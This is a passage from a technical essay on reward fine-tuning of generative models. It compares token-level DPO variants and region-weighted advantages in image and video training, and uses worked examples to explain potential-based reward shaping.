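TGDPO beat DPO in all four combinations of model and preference data, by 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark comparing answers. The quality of the earlier DPO model made little difference. Using token rewards from a model with a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 produced a final model with a 42.8% win rate, and using rewards from a model with a 41.7% win rate raised the final result only to 43.9%. Zhu and colleagues see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact token rewards matter little. Shuffling the rewards among the tokens of an answer could test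 this.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) criticises two other token-level versions of DPO for only redistributing a preference between whole answers. Its own method assumes a preference at every token, but takes it from the same whole-answer label. Each token in the winning answer counts as better than the token at the same step in the losing answer.

### No new judgement

Dividing a score can direct it to the parts that matter most, but it doesn't show whether those parts are good. If the clip of the two-tailed dog has the best whole-sample score in its group, with an advantage of +1, ViPO's example weights give +0.40 to the dog, including its second tail, and +0.10 to the grass. Training then encourages the second tail four times as strongly as the grass. If a clip of a flawless dog scores badly because of its background, the dog still gets most of the penalty.

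Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, make the same objection to ViPO and similar methods: "no region can be rewarded or penalized on its own". They work on generated images that contain text, where an image with a malformed subtitle can win while one with a correct subtitle loses. They therefore add regional judgements from a fine-tuned vision-language model, which finds each piece of text and scores its wording and letter shapes separately. Each piece then gets its own advantage from a comparison with its counterparts in other images, as in SpatialFlow-GRPO. The whole-image advantage dominates the early denoising steps, when the text's position is still unsettled, and the regional advantages dominate later.

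Ni and colleagues consider it a strength that the advantage has the same sign across an image, because this keeps parts of the image from pushing training in opposite directions. They also tried applying the map to the rewards before computing advantages, which allows different signs within an image, but the HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.309. They attribute the drop to objects appearing in different positions in different images, a mismatch that also affects HALO's fixed patches.

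Some shares can be positive and others negative, though. SCAR, which Chen and colleagues compared with their own method, uses Shapley values, which measure how much a part changes the score on average when it is added to different combinations of the other parts. A harmful sentence can get a negative value while the values still add up to the total. This can protect good parts of a bad answer, but only if the score responds to the fault. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, decomposing a reward doesn't correct a badly specified reward model.

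### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

A reward added during training can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. Their theorem says that this policy stays the best if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

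$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, apart from a condition on the final state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and at $\gamma = 1$ they count fully. Without more knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. The rider loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every move towards the goal earns 3 extra points, a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the extra points instead come from a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the move back also loses 3 points, and the two moves together lose 2 points, as they did without the extra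 points.

With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards along a path add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because the terms in between cancel. The first state is the same for every path, so the ranking of paths can change only if their final states have different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the potential at the end must be zero. In one example, two goals earn 0 and 100 points but have potentials of 1,000 and 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the goal that earns 0 points ranks above the one that earns 100.

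The same thing can happen with a regional quality score. Suppose a generator makes an image in two denoising steps, and the first step settles whether the dog will have one tail or two. The extra tail doesn't affect the whole-sample score, but it lowers the regional score, which is 2.0 for the dog with two tails and 2.6 for the dog with one, both halfway and at the end. The starting noise has a potential of zero.

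| | Two tails | One tail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sample score | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Potential-based reward, step 1 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Potential-based reward, step 2 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Total with potential-based rewards | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Total with the regional score added at the end | 5.0 | 5.4 |

With potential-based rewards, the normal dog is ahead after the first step, but the second step cancels that lead, so the image with two tails still ranks first. Adding the regional score at the end puts the normal dog first instead. The scores in HALO, SpatialFlow-GRPO and LoGo are based on the finished sample, and no later step cancels them, so adding them generally changes the goal. The best sample could stay the same if it happened to rank highest on both scores.

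Dividing a reward into parts that add up to the original can leave the training goal unchanged. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's reward among its tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, and shows that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. *RED* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for token rewards whose sum differs from the original reward by a term that depends only on the prompt.

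These guarantees assume that training credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. S2T-RLHF's practical version credits each token only with its own weighted advantage, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. ViPO also lacks the guarantee. If two images have advantages of +1 and −1, these normally cancel at every position, but if the map weights at one position are 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted advantages there sum to +0.3.

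### When to divide and when to add

Dividing the whole-sample score among regions leaves the training goal unchanged, so if that score misses a fault, the faulty sample still scores best. Developers then need a second, regional score to change the goal, but any flaws in that score also become part of the goal, such as LoGo's higher scores for blurry, grey videos. Dividing makes more sense when the whole-sample score already responds to the faults that matter but the model is slow to learn where they are.

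Dividing one score also takes fewer resources than adding a second. ViPO needs no regional labels, and with DINOv2 it increased the time per training step by 1.4% for images and 4.8% for video. SpatialFlow-GRPO needed a reward model trained on annotated edits, and Yang and colleagues list its dependence on regional annotations and a reliable reward model as a limitation. Its regional advantages alone also did not outperform the whole-image advantage, so a second score helps only if it is accurate enough.

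ViPO and SpatialFlow-GRPO used different generators, rewards and benchmarks, so their gains aren't comparable. A direct test could be to train OmniGen2 on SFReward's whole-image score, using ViPO's map to spread that score across the image, and compare the result with SpatialFlow-GRPO. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come mostly from where training applies the score, and the separate regional judgements would add little.
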